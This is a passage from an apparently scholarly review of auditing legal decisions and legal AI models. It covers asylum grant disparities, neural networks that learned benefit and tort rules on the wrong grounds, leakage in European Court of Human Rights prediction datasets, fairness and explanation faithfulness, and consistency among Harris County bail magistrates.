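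Researchers call the resulting differences "refugee roulette", after the title of a 2007 study of American asylum decisions. In Miami's immigration court, Colombian applicants had a 5% chance of winning before one judge and an 88% chance before another. TRAC later compared judges' grant rates for applicants of the same nationality in the same city, counting only those who had a lawyer. Among nine Los Angeles judges who decided 1,109 Armenian cases, the highest and lowest grant rates were 49.2 percentage points apart. Among four Baltimore judges who decided 1,147 Cameroonian cases, the gap was 22.4 points.

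If the Los Angeles judges received similar cases, the two at the extremes would have reached different results in at least 49 of every 100 cases. The law may leave some borderline cases open, as Marmor argued about sentences and vague words, but it is hard to believe that half of all Armenian claims were borderline. Comparing outcomes alone therefore gives strong evidence of inconsistency.

Canadian evidence is more mixed because the Board gives some members particular kinds of cases. *Troubling patterns in Canadian refugee adjudication* (Rehaag, 2008) found that some members granted almost every claim they heard in 2006, while others rarely granted any. The Board explained that members specialize in certain regions and types of claim, but Rehaag accepted this as only a partial explanation. The disparities were still vast in 2018, according to *2018 Refugee Claim Data and IRB Member Recognition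 Rates* (Rehaag, 2019).

In *Judicial Review of Refugee Determinations*, Rehaag (2012) also examined more than 23,000 applications to the Federal Court from 2005 to 2010. The court does not grant refugee status itself but can send a refusal back to the Board. One judge was more than 50 times as likely as another to grant an application. Rehaag concluded that permission for a review depended largely on which judge received the request. He suggested abolishing the permission stage, requiring written reasons or using panels of judges. At a minimum, he wanted a clearer legal test.

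Comparisons like these work only for judges who draw on the same pool of cases. In *Asylum Outcome Continues to Depend on the Judge Assigned*, TRAC warns that judges on different courts may have different grant rates because they hear different claims. Even within one court, a gap in grant rates doesn't show which judge is right. The generous judge may be protecting people who don't qualify, the strict judge may be sending refugees back to danger, or both may be making mistakes. Judges can also have the same grant rate even if all of them disbelieve gay claimants.

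Equal grant rates don't prove consistency. Two judges who each grant 30 of 100 similar claims might agree on all 100, or they might grant entirely different claims and disagree on 60.

The Federal Court's two stages offer a partial check on the quality of decisions. Suppose two judges grant permission equally often, but the cases one of them allows win more often at the full hearing, before a different judge. The judge whose cases win more often is probably better at recognizing strong cases. This check treats the later ruling as correct, so it cannot detect a mistake that the judges at both stages make.

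### Comparing cases that share the relevant facts

Where nobody assigns cases at random, a researcher can instead compare claims that share the same legally relevant facts. *Conditional parity* requires equal grant rates within each set of such claims:

Pr(grant | A, x) = Pr(grant | B, x)

A and B are two groups of claimants, and x stands for the relevant facts, such as the country, the ground of persecution and the available evidence. In the example of the jailed religious minority, conditional parity allows overall grant rates of 70% and 20%, as long as the official treats members of the two religions equally when their claims are equally strong. This is much closer to the legal standard than equal grant rates for everyone. TRAC's tables compare judges in the same way, holding nationality, city and legal representation fixed.

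Choosing x is difficult. Leaving out something important, such as a recent arrest, may make a lawful difference look like bias, while including too much can hide bias. Suppose 100 gay claimants and 100 others have equally strong claims. A judge believes 40 of the gay claimants and 60 of the others, and grants protection only to the claimants he believes, all of whom receive it. In both groups, the grant rate is 100% among claimants he found credible and zero among the rest. Conditional parity therefore holds if x includes the judge's credibility findings, even though he discriminated in making them. An auditor should prefer facts established independently of the judge, but refugee files often contain few of them.

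In Rehaag's 2026 study, the gap in success rates between two groups of refugee claimants varied with how soon they claimed, a pattern that an auditor who ignored timing would miss. Among people who claimed within a year of first entering Canada, those with claims based on gender or sexuality won 36% of Federal Court reviews, and others won 35%. Among people who claimed later, the figures were 38% and 27%. Delay is legally relevant because it may suggest that a person wasn't really afraid. But the Board's guidelines warn members not to draw this conclusion too readily in claims based on sexual orientation, which a person may need years to disclose, and give similar warnings about gender-based violence.

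Rehaag considers three explanations. The Board may hold delay against gender and sexuality claimants unfairly, and the court may correct it. Delay may be a weaker sign of a bad claim in these cases than in others. Or the refusals that reach the court may differ between types of claim. Success rates can't show which explanation is right, but reading what Board members wrote about the delay in each refusal would help.

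## Neural networks that decide tort and benefit cases on the wrong grounds

Nobody can write out the complete rule by which Canada's refugee tribunal decides claims, so researchers can't check exactly whether a model has learned it. Artificial cases avoid this problem because researchers write the rule first, use it to generate correctly labeled cases, and then check whether a model trained on those cases has learned that rule.

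### A benefit with six conditions

Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, invented the hospital travel benefit that van Woerkom and colleagues later used to test the a fortiori constraint. An applicant must meet six conditions:

1. be of pensionable age (60 for women, 65 for men)
2. have paid contributions in at least four of the last five years
3. be the patient's spouse
4. not be absent from the UK
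5. have savings of no more than £3,000
6. live within a certain distance of the hospital if the patient is staying there, or beyond that distance if the patient is an outpatient

A legal concept has "open texture" when no definition fully settles its boundaries. Neural networks seemed promising for such concepts because they learn from decided cases and don't need a definition. Bench-Capon gave his conditions sharp boundaries so that he could check what the networks had learned, but he got much the same results when he blurred those boundaries.

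A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by weighted links. It takes the facts of a case as input and outputs a number between 0 (refuse) and 1 (grant). During training, a program compares this number with the label and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Bench-Capon trained networks with one, two and three layers between input and output on 2,400 cases, half of them eligible. Each case had 12 relevant facts and 52 irrelevant ones. On 2,000 new cases, the networks were right 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75% of the time, respectively.

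He then invented applicants who met the other five conditions and varied their age from 0 to 100. The networks with one and two middle layers gave outputs close to 1 even for young children. The three-layer network's output did depend on age and sex, but its age limit was far too low and differed by 15 years between men and women instead of five. It was also the least accurate of the three. All three networks ignored the distance condition.

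### Why the ordinary test missed the fault

To generate the ineligible applicants, Bench-Capon made an equal number fail each condition and filled in their other facts at random. Most of them therefore failed several conditions. Cor Steging, Silja Renooij and Bart Verheij, who repeated the experiment in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, put the average at 4.1. Here are four invented applicants and the answers of a network that ignores age and distance:

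| Applicant | Conditions failed | Correct answer | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, 71 | None | Grant | Grant |
| Colin, 34 | Age, contributions, savings | Refuse | Refuse |
| Priya, 52 | Age, distance, not the patient's spouse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Martin, 40 | Age | Refuse | Grant |

Colin and Priya are too young to qualify, but the network rejects their applications on other grounds. The fault is visible only in Martin's case, and applicants like him are rare in this kind of data.

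Bench-Capon estimated how often a network that knows only four of the eligibility conditions would accept an ineligible applicant. In a set of 2,400 applicants, 1,200 are ineligible, and he generated 800 of those to fail one of the four conditions. He assumed that each of the other 400 has an even chance of failing each of the four by accident. Then 400 × (1/2)⁴ = 25 of them would pass all four, so the network would make 25 mistakes in 2,400 cases and be about 99% accurate.

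With the ranges of values that Steging, Renooij and Verheij used, the score would be even higher. A random applicant has a 3/16 chance of enough contributions, a 1/2 chance of being the spouse, a 1/2 chance of being in the country and about a 3/10 chance of savings below the limit. The chance of meeting all four conditions is therefore 1.4%, or about six of the 400. A network that ignored age and distance would score about 99.8%, and an accuracy-based audit could easily miss the difference between that and a perfect score.

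When Bench-Capon tested the networks on ineligible applicants who each failed exactly one condition, their accuracy fell to between 72% and 77%. A network that applied four conditions perfectly and ignored two would have scored 83%, so the networks must have made other mistakes.

Such a network could score well on group fairness metrics. Suppose applicants are spread evenly in age from 0 to 100 and all meet the other five conditions. About 41% of the women and 36% of the men are old enough to qualify, so correct decisions fail demographic parity. A network that ignores age and sex grants every application. It satisfies demographic parity, and it satisfies equalized odds because recall and the false positive rate are both 100% for each sex.

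### Changing the training data

Bench-Capon retrained the networks on data in which each ineligible applicant failed only one condition, so a network could no longer ignore a condition without making many mistakes in training. The three-layer network never learned this harder task properly, but the other two scored about 98% on applicants who failed a single condition. They now set the age limit at 45 for women and 50 for men, still 15 years too low but with the correct five-year gap.

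On the original test, the one-layer network scored 99.25% both before and after retraining. Its accuracy gave no sign that its reasons had improved.

Bench-Capon points out that real claims might resemble the second kind of training data more than the first, because people tend to apply for a benefit only if they have some chance of getting it. Those who fail would then often fail on only one or two conditions. But this assumes that claimants roughly know the rules, and he was wary of relying on that assumption.

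The 2021 replication used modern software and also tried much larger training sets. It added *dedicated test sets* for age and distance, in which every applicant meets the other five conditions, so only a network that has learned the chosen condition can answer correctly. These are the average accuracies of the one-layer network over 50 repetitions:

| Training data | Ordinary test | Applicants failing one condition | Age test | Distance test |
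|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 cases, often several failures | 99.0% | 72.4% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 2,400 cases, one failure each | 96.1% | 90.5% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| 50,000 cases, often several failures | 99.8% | 81.0% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 50,000 cases, one failure each | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

A network that refused everyone would score 57.5% on the age test, and the network in the first row scored lower. Twenty times as much data of the same kind helped less than 2,400 better-chosen cases. With the smaller training sets, the repair lowered accuracy on the ordinary test by almost three percentage points, so an auditor who compared only scores on that test would have picked the worse network.

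The networks could learn both conditions. When the researchers reduced the rule to age and distance and removed the irrelevant facts, accuracy on both dedicated sets was about 98% or higher, even with cases generated in the original way. Ignoring distance would now have lowered a network's accuracy on the ordinary test by almost ten percentage points.

### Dutch tort law

The researchers next chose a real rule, from the part of Dutch law that decides when someone must pay for damage they have caused. Steging, Renooij and colleagues (2023), in *Arguments, rules and cases in law*, give the text of articles 6:162 and 6:163 of the Dutch Civil Code and turn it into five conditions. A person has a duty to repair damage if:

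- there is damage
- the person's act caused it
- the act is *imputable* to the person, meaning that it results from their fault or from a cause for which the law or common opinion holds them answerable
- the act is unlawful, meaning that it breaks an unwritten rule of proper social conduct, or violates a right or a statutory duty without justification
- where the act violates a statutory duty, the purpose of that duty is to protect against this kind of damage

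These conditions depend on ten yes-or-no facts, which allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases. The duty exists in 112 of them. Networks trained on 5,000 examples, which covered all the possible cases, were almost perfect on every test. *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* notes that a lookup table would have done just as well. The researchers therefore also trained networks on only 500 examples, and these still scored between 98% and 99% on an ordinary test.

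The dedicated set for imputability contains the 128 cases that meet the other four conditions. The act is imputable in 112 of them, so always predicting a duty to pay would score 87.5%. The networks trained on 500 examples scored between 91% and 94%. They were nearly always right when there was a duty to pay, but they often predicted one in the 16 cases where the person was not answerable for the damage.

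The researchers report inconsistent figures for how often this happened. The three-layer network's average accuracy of 91.45% means about 11 mistakes in 128 cases. If it made no mistakes on the imputable cases, as they report, it got about 68% of the 16 others wrong. But they conclude that it got 87.5% of those 16 wrong, because its average output on them was 0.875. Both averages are supposed to cover the same 50 runs, but they can't both be right if an output above 0.5 counts as a yes. Eleven outputs of at most 1 and five below 0.5 would average less than 0.85.

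The figure of 0.875 most likely comes from a single run, with each answer counted as 0 or 1, since 14 mistakes in 16 cases give exactly 0.875. The corresponding figure for lawful acts is 0.018, which matches one mistake in the 56 lawful cases of another dedicated set. A network with 14 mistakes would score 89.1% on the imputability set, well within the usual variation between runs. On either figure, the network got most of the non-imputable cases wrong.

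The training data probably explain why. The 500 examples covered 362 of the 1,024 possible cases (35.35%). This total matches a sample containing all 112 cases with a duty, many of them repeated, and 250 of the 912 without one. On average, such a sample includes only four or five of the 16 cases that fail only the imputability condition. Every other case without a duty fails some other condition, so a network can classify it correctly without using imputability.

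In *Responsible AI*, a talk at Imperial College London, Steging (2022) reported a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.26 alongside the 91.45%. This coefficient is 1 for perfect answers and about 0 for answers unrelated to the correct ones, so a network can't get a high value just by outputting yes most of the time.

### Testing one condition at a time

From these experiments, the researchers derived a method with three steps:

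1. Measure the model's accuracy on ordinary cases, and continue only if it is high enough.
2. Use expert knowledge of the law to build a dedicated test set for each condition worth checking.
3. Compare the model's answers on those sets with the correct ones, looking at which cases it gets wrong as well as the overall score.

The method resembles unit testing, in which programmers check each part of a program separately. It doesn't require access to the inside of a model, so an auditor could use it on a secret formula if the owner let them submit test cases.

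It would also expose the phone-company model from the carer's allowance example. The auditor would give every test applicant a low income, have half of them live with their relative, and fill in all other facts at random. Sharing a phone company would then be unrelated to sharing a home, so the model's accuracy would fall from 80% to about 50%. The test would work even if the auditor didn't suspect phone companies, as long as they were among the recorded facts.

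The main limitation is that someone must already know the condition. Bench-Capon had written all six conditions himself, so he could tell that his networks had missed two. If he had known only the four they learned, he would have had no reason to suspect that any were missing. But someone who knows the complete rule can write it into an ordinary program, and so has little reason to train a network.

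The method is more useful when people know part of the rule. Lawyers may be unable to define when common opinion holds someone answerable, but they can be confident that a justified violation of a right is not in itself unlawful. Steging's advice for such areas is to "test what you do know", and in the talk Steging named predictions of real court cases as the next step. A network that passes these tests could still have faults in the part of the law that nobody had tested.

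Other kinds of program have missed conditions of the same benefit. According to Steging and colleagues, a program called HeRo produced a highly accurate set of rules that omitted the contributions condition. In another project, an expert explained why the program's answers were wrong in particular cases. After six explanations, its rules were very accurate, with only a slight error in the distance limit. This repair also depended on someone who knew the law, but explaining individual mistakes may be easier than designing a whole training set.

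### What explanation methods revealed

An auditor who doesn't know the rule might hope to discover it by examining the network. In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij tried two popular methods, SHAP and LIME, on the benefit networks. SHAP uses a formula from game theory to divide the credit for a prediction among the facts of the case. LIME makes small changes to a case, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple model to the results. Both methods rank the facts by their influence.

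SHAP revealed the fault in the network trained on 2,400 cases with several failures. Sex and patient type were missing from the 20 most influential facts, and distance had no more influence than the irrelevant facts. But for the network trained on 50,000 such cases, SHAP gave every relevant fact except sex a high influence, and sex could be expected to have little influence because it matters only for people aged 60 to 64. An auditor would probably have approved this network, although it scored only 60% and 64% on the dedicated tests for age and distance. LIME, applied to fewer cases, didn't contradict these results.

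A fact can influence a decision in the wrong way. Suppose a network applies the distance condition backwards, paying people who live far from a spouse staying in the hospital or near a spouse who is an outpatient. Distance and patient type would influence its decisions as much as they would in a correct network, so a ranking of facts by influence could look the same.

SHAP was still useful for separating most of the 12 relevant facts from the 52 irrelevant ones. If a fact that the law requires has almost no influence, an auditor has good reason to investigate. Finding that the legally relevant facts are influential is much weaker evidence that the network applies the law correctly, because it doesn't show how the network combines them.

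### Do legal benchmarks for language models score reasons?

Language models can write out reasons for their answers, so a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) could grade those reasons too, but most studies don't. *A rapid evidence review of evaluation techniques for large language models* (Kelsall, Tan and colleagues, 2025) covers 140 studies of legal uses published since March 2023. The most common measures were the F1 score, recall, accuracy and precision, each used in 30% to 42% of the studies. Of the 24 studies that predicted court judgments, 23 had the model choose from a set of outcomes, such as guilty or not guilty, and only six included a reasoning task.

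The Legal Safety Score of Tripathi and colleagues, one measure in the review, combines an F1 score with a check that a model answers consistently across caste, religion and gender. It can reveal bias that accuracy alone would miss. But a model that ignored a legal condition for everyone could still score highly if that condition rarely decided a case by itself, as in Bench-Capon's data.

Written reasons are also hard to grade. Kelsall and colleagues warn that a language model can produce a plausible justification for a wrong answer, or one that doesn't reflect how it reached the answer. Experts can disagree too. In a study by Ma and colleagues, experienced lawyers who looked for conflicting clauses in contracts together identified 43 conflicts, but only two of the lawyers gave similar answers. A benchmark that accepts only one reference answer could therefore mark good legal work as wrong.

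*There is no free benchmark*, published by Guha, Zhang and colleagues in July 2026, describes cost as another obstacle. Checking open-ended legal answers usually requires trained lawyers, often several for each answer. The correct answer to a question about eviction can also differ between counties and change from year to year. Guha and colleagues find few public legal benchmarks, and none for large areas of practical work such as drafting briefs or answering research questions. Some existing benchmarks test reasoning, but without the tools that lawyers use.

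High scores can also come from easy cases, as they did in Bench-Capon's experiment. Guha and colleagues report that the company Paxton AI advertised accuracy above 94% for a tool that classifies how one case treats another. The task in the test was to identify whether one case had explicitly overruled another, which even programs that only count words can do almost perfectly.

They also give a medical example of what a narrower test can reveal. A program for detecting collapsed lungs on X-rays had an area under the ROC curve of 0.87 overall, but only 0.77 for patients without a chest drain. Chest drains treat collapsed lungs, so the program may have been recognizing patients whom doctors had already diagnosed.

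A benchmark can test reasoning without grading written reasons if its designers choose the cases carefully. *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (2025) describes a program that generates puzzles about witnesses. In a simple puzzle, Anna might say that the suspect was at home, Bram that Anna is lying, and Carla that Bram is lying. If nobody challenges Carla, we should disbelieve Bram and accept Anna's statement. The program builds a network of arguments that attack one another, then translates it into ordinary language, so the designers know the correct answer and can make the puzzles as complex as they like.

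The language models tested in 2025 often failed even simple puzzles, and models designed for reasoning made mistakes on more complex ones. Models have improved greatly since then, so we can't infer much about current systems from those results. But the program can generate new puzzles for each test, which makes it harder for a model to succeed by memorizing published answers, and no lawyer has to grade the answers.

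## Predicting and explaining European Court of Human Rights cases

In the benefit and tort experiments, researchers knew the complete rule before they trained a network. For most real courts, they have only past decisions. Many researchers have used decisions from the European Court of Human Rights, which publishes its judgments online. It hears people's complaints against European states under the European Convention on Human Rights, whose articles cover matters such as torture (Article 3), fair trials (Article 6) and freedom of expression (Article 10).

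A model usually receives the section of the judgment that describes the facts. *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (T.Y.S.S, Xu and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes several things the model might predict. Predicting which articles the applicant says the state violated mostly requires recognizing the topic. A description of government surveillance suggests the right to private life, whether or not the complaint is justified. Predicting which violations the court found is harder, because the model must get both the topic and the verdict right. Judges already know the allegations, so in the most realistic task the model receives them too and predicts which ones the court accepted. A simpler task is to predict whether the court found any violation.

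### Facts written by the court

The main objection to all these tasks is that the court writes the facts. Its staff draft them during the proceedings and don't finalize them until the court has decided. The staff may leave out facts that turned out not to matter and emphasize those that did, so a model can learn to recognize a decision the court has already made.

Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, call this classifying judgments. They reserve the word "forecasting" for predictions from documents written before the outcome. The court produces such documents when it sends a government a summary of a complaint, often years before the judgment. Medvedeva and colleagues trained three models on each kind of document, using the same cases, to predict whether the court found any violation. These are the lowest and highest macro F1 scores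 of the three:

| Year of decision | Facts from the final judgment | Summaries written earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.75–0.82 | 0.58–0.66 |
| 2017 | 0.78–0.84 | 0.64–0.66 |
| 2018 | 0.78–0.86 | 0.64–0.67 |
| 2019 | 0.79–0.92 | 0.60–0.65 |
| 2020 | 0.56–0.62 | 0.57–0.61 |

The researchers looked for an explanation of the 2020 results and found none. Forecasting was much harder in the other years. The best forecasting model for 2019 was right in 67% of cases, compared with 58% for always answering "violation".

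Hindsight may not explain the whole difference. The early summary gives only the applicant's account, while the final facts also cover the government's side, and that is a legitimate reason for predictions to improve. Length doesn't seem to matter much, since one model did about as well when the researchers cut the final facts to the length of the summaries.

### Giveaway words and paragraph numbers

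T.Y.S.S and colleagues found cruder signals in a widely used version of the data. The court had rejected about 2,600 of the 7,000 training cases as inadmissible, often for a procedural reason such as a missed deadline, without examining whether the state violated anyone's rights. The dataset labels these cases "no violation". The facts in these cases almost always begin with a standard sentence about the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer. Other judgments put this information in an earlier section, which the dataset omits. The word "represented" is therefore associated with the "no violation" label. So are low paragraph numbers, because no numbered section comes before the facts in inadmissible cases.

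A model trained on these texts had a macro F1 of 81, which fell to 51 when the researchers removed the paragraph numbers from the test cases. But a model retrained without paragraph numbers scored 83, so it must have used other information that worked just as well. Adding the word "represented" to the facts of a case with a violation could reverse a model's prediction.

The researchers then tried to remove more signals that a legal expert considered irrelevant. They added small networks that used the main model's internal representation of a case to predict the accused state, the length of the text and whether it contained suspicious words. They trained the main model to make these predictions fail. Its macro F1 was still about 82.

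The similar scores don't show that the model had started relying on the law. T.Y.S.S and colleagues measured what share of the paragraphs that most influenced the model an expert had also marked as relevant. This overlap was 30% for the original model and 34% after all the changes, compared with 28% for paragraphs chosen at random. On the harder task of predicting which articles the court found violated, overlap rose from 40% to 46%, with 37% expected by chance. Experts might disagree about which paragraphs matter, so it is unclear how much overlap to expect from a good model.

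### Group scores in FairLex

The first broad test of group fairness for models that read legal texts was *FairLex*, a benchmark covering this court and courts in the United States, Switzerland and China. Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues (2022), in *FairLex*, call a model fair if it performs equally well for every group. For the European court, they compared macro F1 scores for predicting violated articles:

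| Group | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Cases against Central and Eastern European states | 70.2 |
| Cases against other states | 48.7 |
| Male applicants | 54.4 |
| Female applicants | 60.6 |
| Applicants aged 35 or under | 46.2 |
| Applicants aged 36 to 65 | 59.7 |
| Applicants over 65 | 56.5 |

Some of these gaps are uncertain. Chalkidis and colleagues describe the gender gap as 16.2 points, but the scores they report differ by 6.2. Another of their tables implies a gap of about 17 points between the groups of states, not 21.5. They also inferred applicants' gender from words such as pronouns, and their age from birth years in the text. They left out applicants whose details they couldn't identify.

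None of the training methods tested to reduce such gaps worked reliably. One method gives extra weight to the group on which the model is doing worst. It raised the worst group's score from 44.9 to 49.8 when cases were grouped by accused state, but lowered it from 46.2 to 44.3 when they were grouped by age.

Equal performance is also a weak standard because it doesn't account for whom the mistakes harm. Suppose a model judges 100 complaints against each of two groups of states, and 50 in each group are justified. In the first group, its only mistakes are missing 20 justified complaints. In the second, its only mistakes are accepting 20 unjustified ones. Accuracy is 80% and macro F1 is 0.79 in both groups, but the mistakes in the first group all hurt applicants and those in the second all hurt governments. Equal opportunity would reveal the difference, since recall is 60% in the first group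 and 100% in the second.

A model can also be equally accurate for two groups but more confident in its mistakes about one of them. *Fairness Beyond Performance* (T.Y.S.S and Chowdhury, 2025) illustrates this with a model that gets six of eight cases right for men and six of eight for women, but is much more confident in its mistakes about women. A lawyer who checked only the uncertain predictions would miss those mistakes.

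Researchers measured this problem on FairLex by comparing each correct prediction with each incorrect one and counting how often the model was more confident in the incorrect one. Random confidence would give 50%. The figure was 10% for cases against Central and Eastern European states and 28% for cases against other states. By age, it was 9% for applicants aged 36 to 65 and 26% for those aged 35 or under. A second measure gives the opposite ranking for the two groups of accused states, but it is highest for the largest group in all three comparisons, so it may reflect group size. Methods that reduced gaps in performance often widened gaps in reliability. The models in this study also scored higher for men than for women, the reverse of the original FairLex result, so neither study is good evidence of a stable gender gap.

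### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation of a model's prediction is *plausible* if it looks reasonable to a human reader, and *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached the prediction. If a model predicts a violation because the text mentions a particular country, but the explanation highlights a paragraph about overcrowded cells, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful. If a model relies on the word "represented" and the explanation highlights that word, the explanation is faithful, even though a lawyer would not find it plausible.

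Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023), in *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, tested whether fairer models also have better explanations. They used 4,500 cases from the court, each with one violated article out of five, and compared models trained in different ways. To measure plausibility, they checked how many paragraphs from a reference set of relevant ones the explanation also picked out. They measured faithfulness by how well the highlighted text alone supported the prediction. Three of their eight models show the pattern:

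| Training method | F1, Eastern European states | F1, other states | Overlap with reference paragraphs | Faithfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.1 | 83.3 | 48.8 | 77.4 |
| Penalty for overconfidence | 84.2 | 87.1 | 49.9 | 78.8 |
| Selecting paragraphs first, then predicting from those alone | 81.9 | 81.3 | 57.1 | 73.2 |

The method that selects paragraphs first gave the most plausible explanations but didn't narrow the gap between the states. The penalty for overconfidence improved scores for both groups but widened the gap. Brandl and colleagues conclude that fairness and explanation quality vary independently. Eight models with gaps of at most three points are limited evidence for this, but they show that improving one doesn't always improve the other.

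The ordinary model's gap was 0.2 points, far smaller than in FairLex. One likely reason is that every case in this subset had a violation, so the model only had to identify which article was violated.

### A debiasing method that changed the explanations

El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, studied the same question with a different method on 11,000 cases. They describe the labels as alleged violations, but the version of the dataset they used records the violations the court found.

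Their method draws on a theory from social psychology that stereotypes vary along two dimensions, warmth and competence. The researchers chose 38 pairs of opposites, such as "honest" and "deceptive", and added a penalty to the training of LegalBERT, a language model trained on legal texts. For each pair, the penalty is

max(0, cos + 0.5)

Here cos measures how similar the model's internal representations of the two words are, from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite directions). A pair with a similarity of 0.2 receives a penalty of 0.7, and the penalty disappears once the similarity falls to −0.5. Training therefore pushes the representations of opposites apart, but as El Kacemi and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't remove any association between a social group and, say, dishonesty.

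They measured faithfulness by *sufficiency*. The researchers used SHAP to rank the tokens (words or parts of words) by their influence on a prediction, kept only the top 1%, 5% or 10%, replaced the rest with blanks, and ran the model again. The sufficiency score is the resulting drop in the predicted chance of a violation, so lower scores are better. If the chance falls from 80% to 78%, the score is 0.02, and the selected tokens nearly account for the prediction by themselves. If it falls from 80% to 55%, the score is 0.25.

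The researchers trained each model five times from different random starting points, or seeds. As a control, they repeated the experiment with the same words in randomly shuffled pairs. The average results before and after adding the penalty were:

| | Pairs of opposites | Shuffled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Macro F1 | 0.670 → 0.656 | 0.661 → 0.657 |
| Gap in predicted violations, gender | 0.149 → 0.156 | 0.157 → 0.151 |
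| Gap in predicted violations, ethnicity | 0.119 → 0.117 | 0.121 → 0.121 |
| Sufficiency, top 5% of tokens | 0.128 → 0.170 | 0.123 → 0.162 |

The small changes in F1 and the group gaps are within the normal variation between seeds. Sufficiency got worse with all five seeds, and the shuffled pairs had the same effect, so the meaning of the pairs wasn't responsible. Another control with pairs such as "man" and "woman" didn't reduce the gaps either.

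The evidence that the explanations became less faithful is weaker. Keeping more of the influential words should bring the prediction closer to the original, but for the ordinary model, keeping 10% of the tokens worked hardly any better than keeping 1%, and for the debiased model it worked worse. The measure may partly reflect how the models react to text with most of its words blanked out, which is very different from the texts they learned from. El Kacemi and colleagues recognize this problem. A second way of ranking the words gave similar results, but it depends on the same blanking test. The effect was also weak and mixed in BERT, a general-purpose model.

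The group comparisons have serious limits too. The "gender" group contains every text with a gendered word, whether "he" or "she", so the study compares 931 such texts with 69 others and provides no evidence about differences between men and women. The "ethnicity" group consists of 136 texts containing words such as "Roma", "refugee" or "minority". These cases may involve different kinds of complaint from the rest and have a different base rate of violations.

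The researchers left three articles out of their main conclusions because the test set contained too few violations of them. One was Article 14, which prohibits discrimination and had only 16 violations. LegalBERT could process only 512 tokens at a time. About 80% of the training texts were longer, so the researchers kept the beginning and end of each and cut the middle, which might have contained a decisive fact.

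The study is still a useful warning for auditors, because the explanation scores changed clearly without any change in the group gaps. None of the methods made the model fairer, so the study can't show what happens to explanations when a model becomes fairer.

Even a perfectly faithful explanation may not reveal unequal treatment. Suppose a model decides whether trials took too long and always relies on the paragraph about their length. It finds a violation after five years if the case is against one state, but only after seven if it is against another. The explanations would highlight the right paragraph every time. Conversely, a model that relied on a legally irrelevant word, such as "represented", could have equal scores for every group. An auditor therefore needs to check the model's reasons and its treatment of groups separately.

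One could detect the unequal time limits by changing only the accused state, but this is difficult with real judgments because, as Brandl and colleagues note, the names of places and organizations also reveal the state. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that without causal assumptions, observational data can't establish whether a model's explanations are fair either.

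### Written reasons from a language model

Newer language models can write a legal analysis instead of highlighting words. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, since overtaken by newer models, on 22 recent freedom of expression cases. The model received the court's version of the facts, the relevant national law and a list of the precedents the court had cited. It predicted between 77% and 82% of the outcomes correctly, depending on which of three sets of instructions it was given. Always answering "violation" would have scored 77%.

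Three law students compared the model's analyses with the court's own and rated how thoroughly they covered each legal step. Detailed instructions from a legal expert raised the average rating from 3.95 to 4.45 out of 5 but did not improve the predictions. Analyses averaged 4.27 when they led to the right outcome and 4.20 when they led to the wrong one. With so few cases, and most ratings near the top of the scale, the study could easily have missed a modest relationship between the ratings and the accuracy of the predictions.

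One case concerned printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner in Türkiye. The court found no violation, partly because checking large numbers of loose pages for hidden messages would have overburdened prison staff. GPT-5.4 missed this reason. With the expert's instructions, it also wrote that the restriction was probably unlawful, which would have been enough to find a violation, but it then moved to the next step without reaching a firm conclusion. The court had accepted that the restriction was lawful because neither side disputed it, and the model had no access to the parties' arguments, which showed this.

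## Bail judges in Harris County who disagree on similar cases

Labels taken from past court decisions often come from many judges, who may decide similar cases differently. If two past decisions conflict, no consistent rule can match both, and it is unclear what high accuracy would mean. Bail hearings in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, are well suited to studying this disagreement because 21 magistrates there made thousands of the same kind of decision.

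### What the magistrates decide

A federal lawsuit over the county's bail system for misdemeanors (minor crimes) ended in 2019 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces. Most people arrested for misdemeanors now go home without paying. In six categories of more serious cases, such as domestic violence or a new offense while awaiting trial, the person may have to attend a hearing. The magistrate can then grant a personal bond, which requires no payment in advance, or a secured bond, which the person must pay for before release. The decree is still in force after a federal judge refused to end it in October 2026 (Nguyen, 2026, *Harris County's cashless bail policy for misdemeanors upheld*).

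The Harris County Criminal Courts at Law's *Rules of Court* (2025) give magistrates complete discretion to grant a personal bond but much less freedom to keep someone in jail. Before setting bail the person can't afford, a magistrate must find clear and convincing evidence that nothing less restrictive would reasonably protect the public or prevent flight, and must explain why on the record.

*Monitoring Pretrial Reform in Harris County* (Garrett, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports to the court on how the county is following the decree. In 2015, 55% of white and 39% of black misdemeanor defendants were released before trial; since 2019, the monitors have found very little difference. The reform looks successful by a group fairness metric, but the release rates provide little evidence of how magistrates decide, because most of these defendants never have a hearing. The monitors admire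 the care in most rulings but still want more consistent hearings.

### Many good trees for each magistrate

In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked whether a short formula could reproduce each magistrate's decisions. Two of the researchers, Brandon Garrett and Songman Kang, also belong to the monitoring team. The study used 22,361 cases from 2020 to early 2025, in which magistrates granted a personal bond 17.5% of the time. This rate covers only cases that needed a hearing, because the study excluded personal bonds that a magistrate had approved on paper without one.

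The formulas were small decision trees, and several different trees may fit a magistrate's decisions about equally well. For Judge 17, one tree that fits well uses the defendant's age, while another uses a medical condition instead. A researcher who trained only the first tree might conclude that age mattered to this magistrate.

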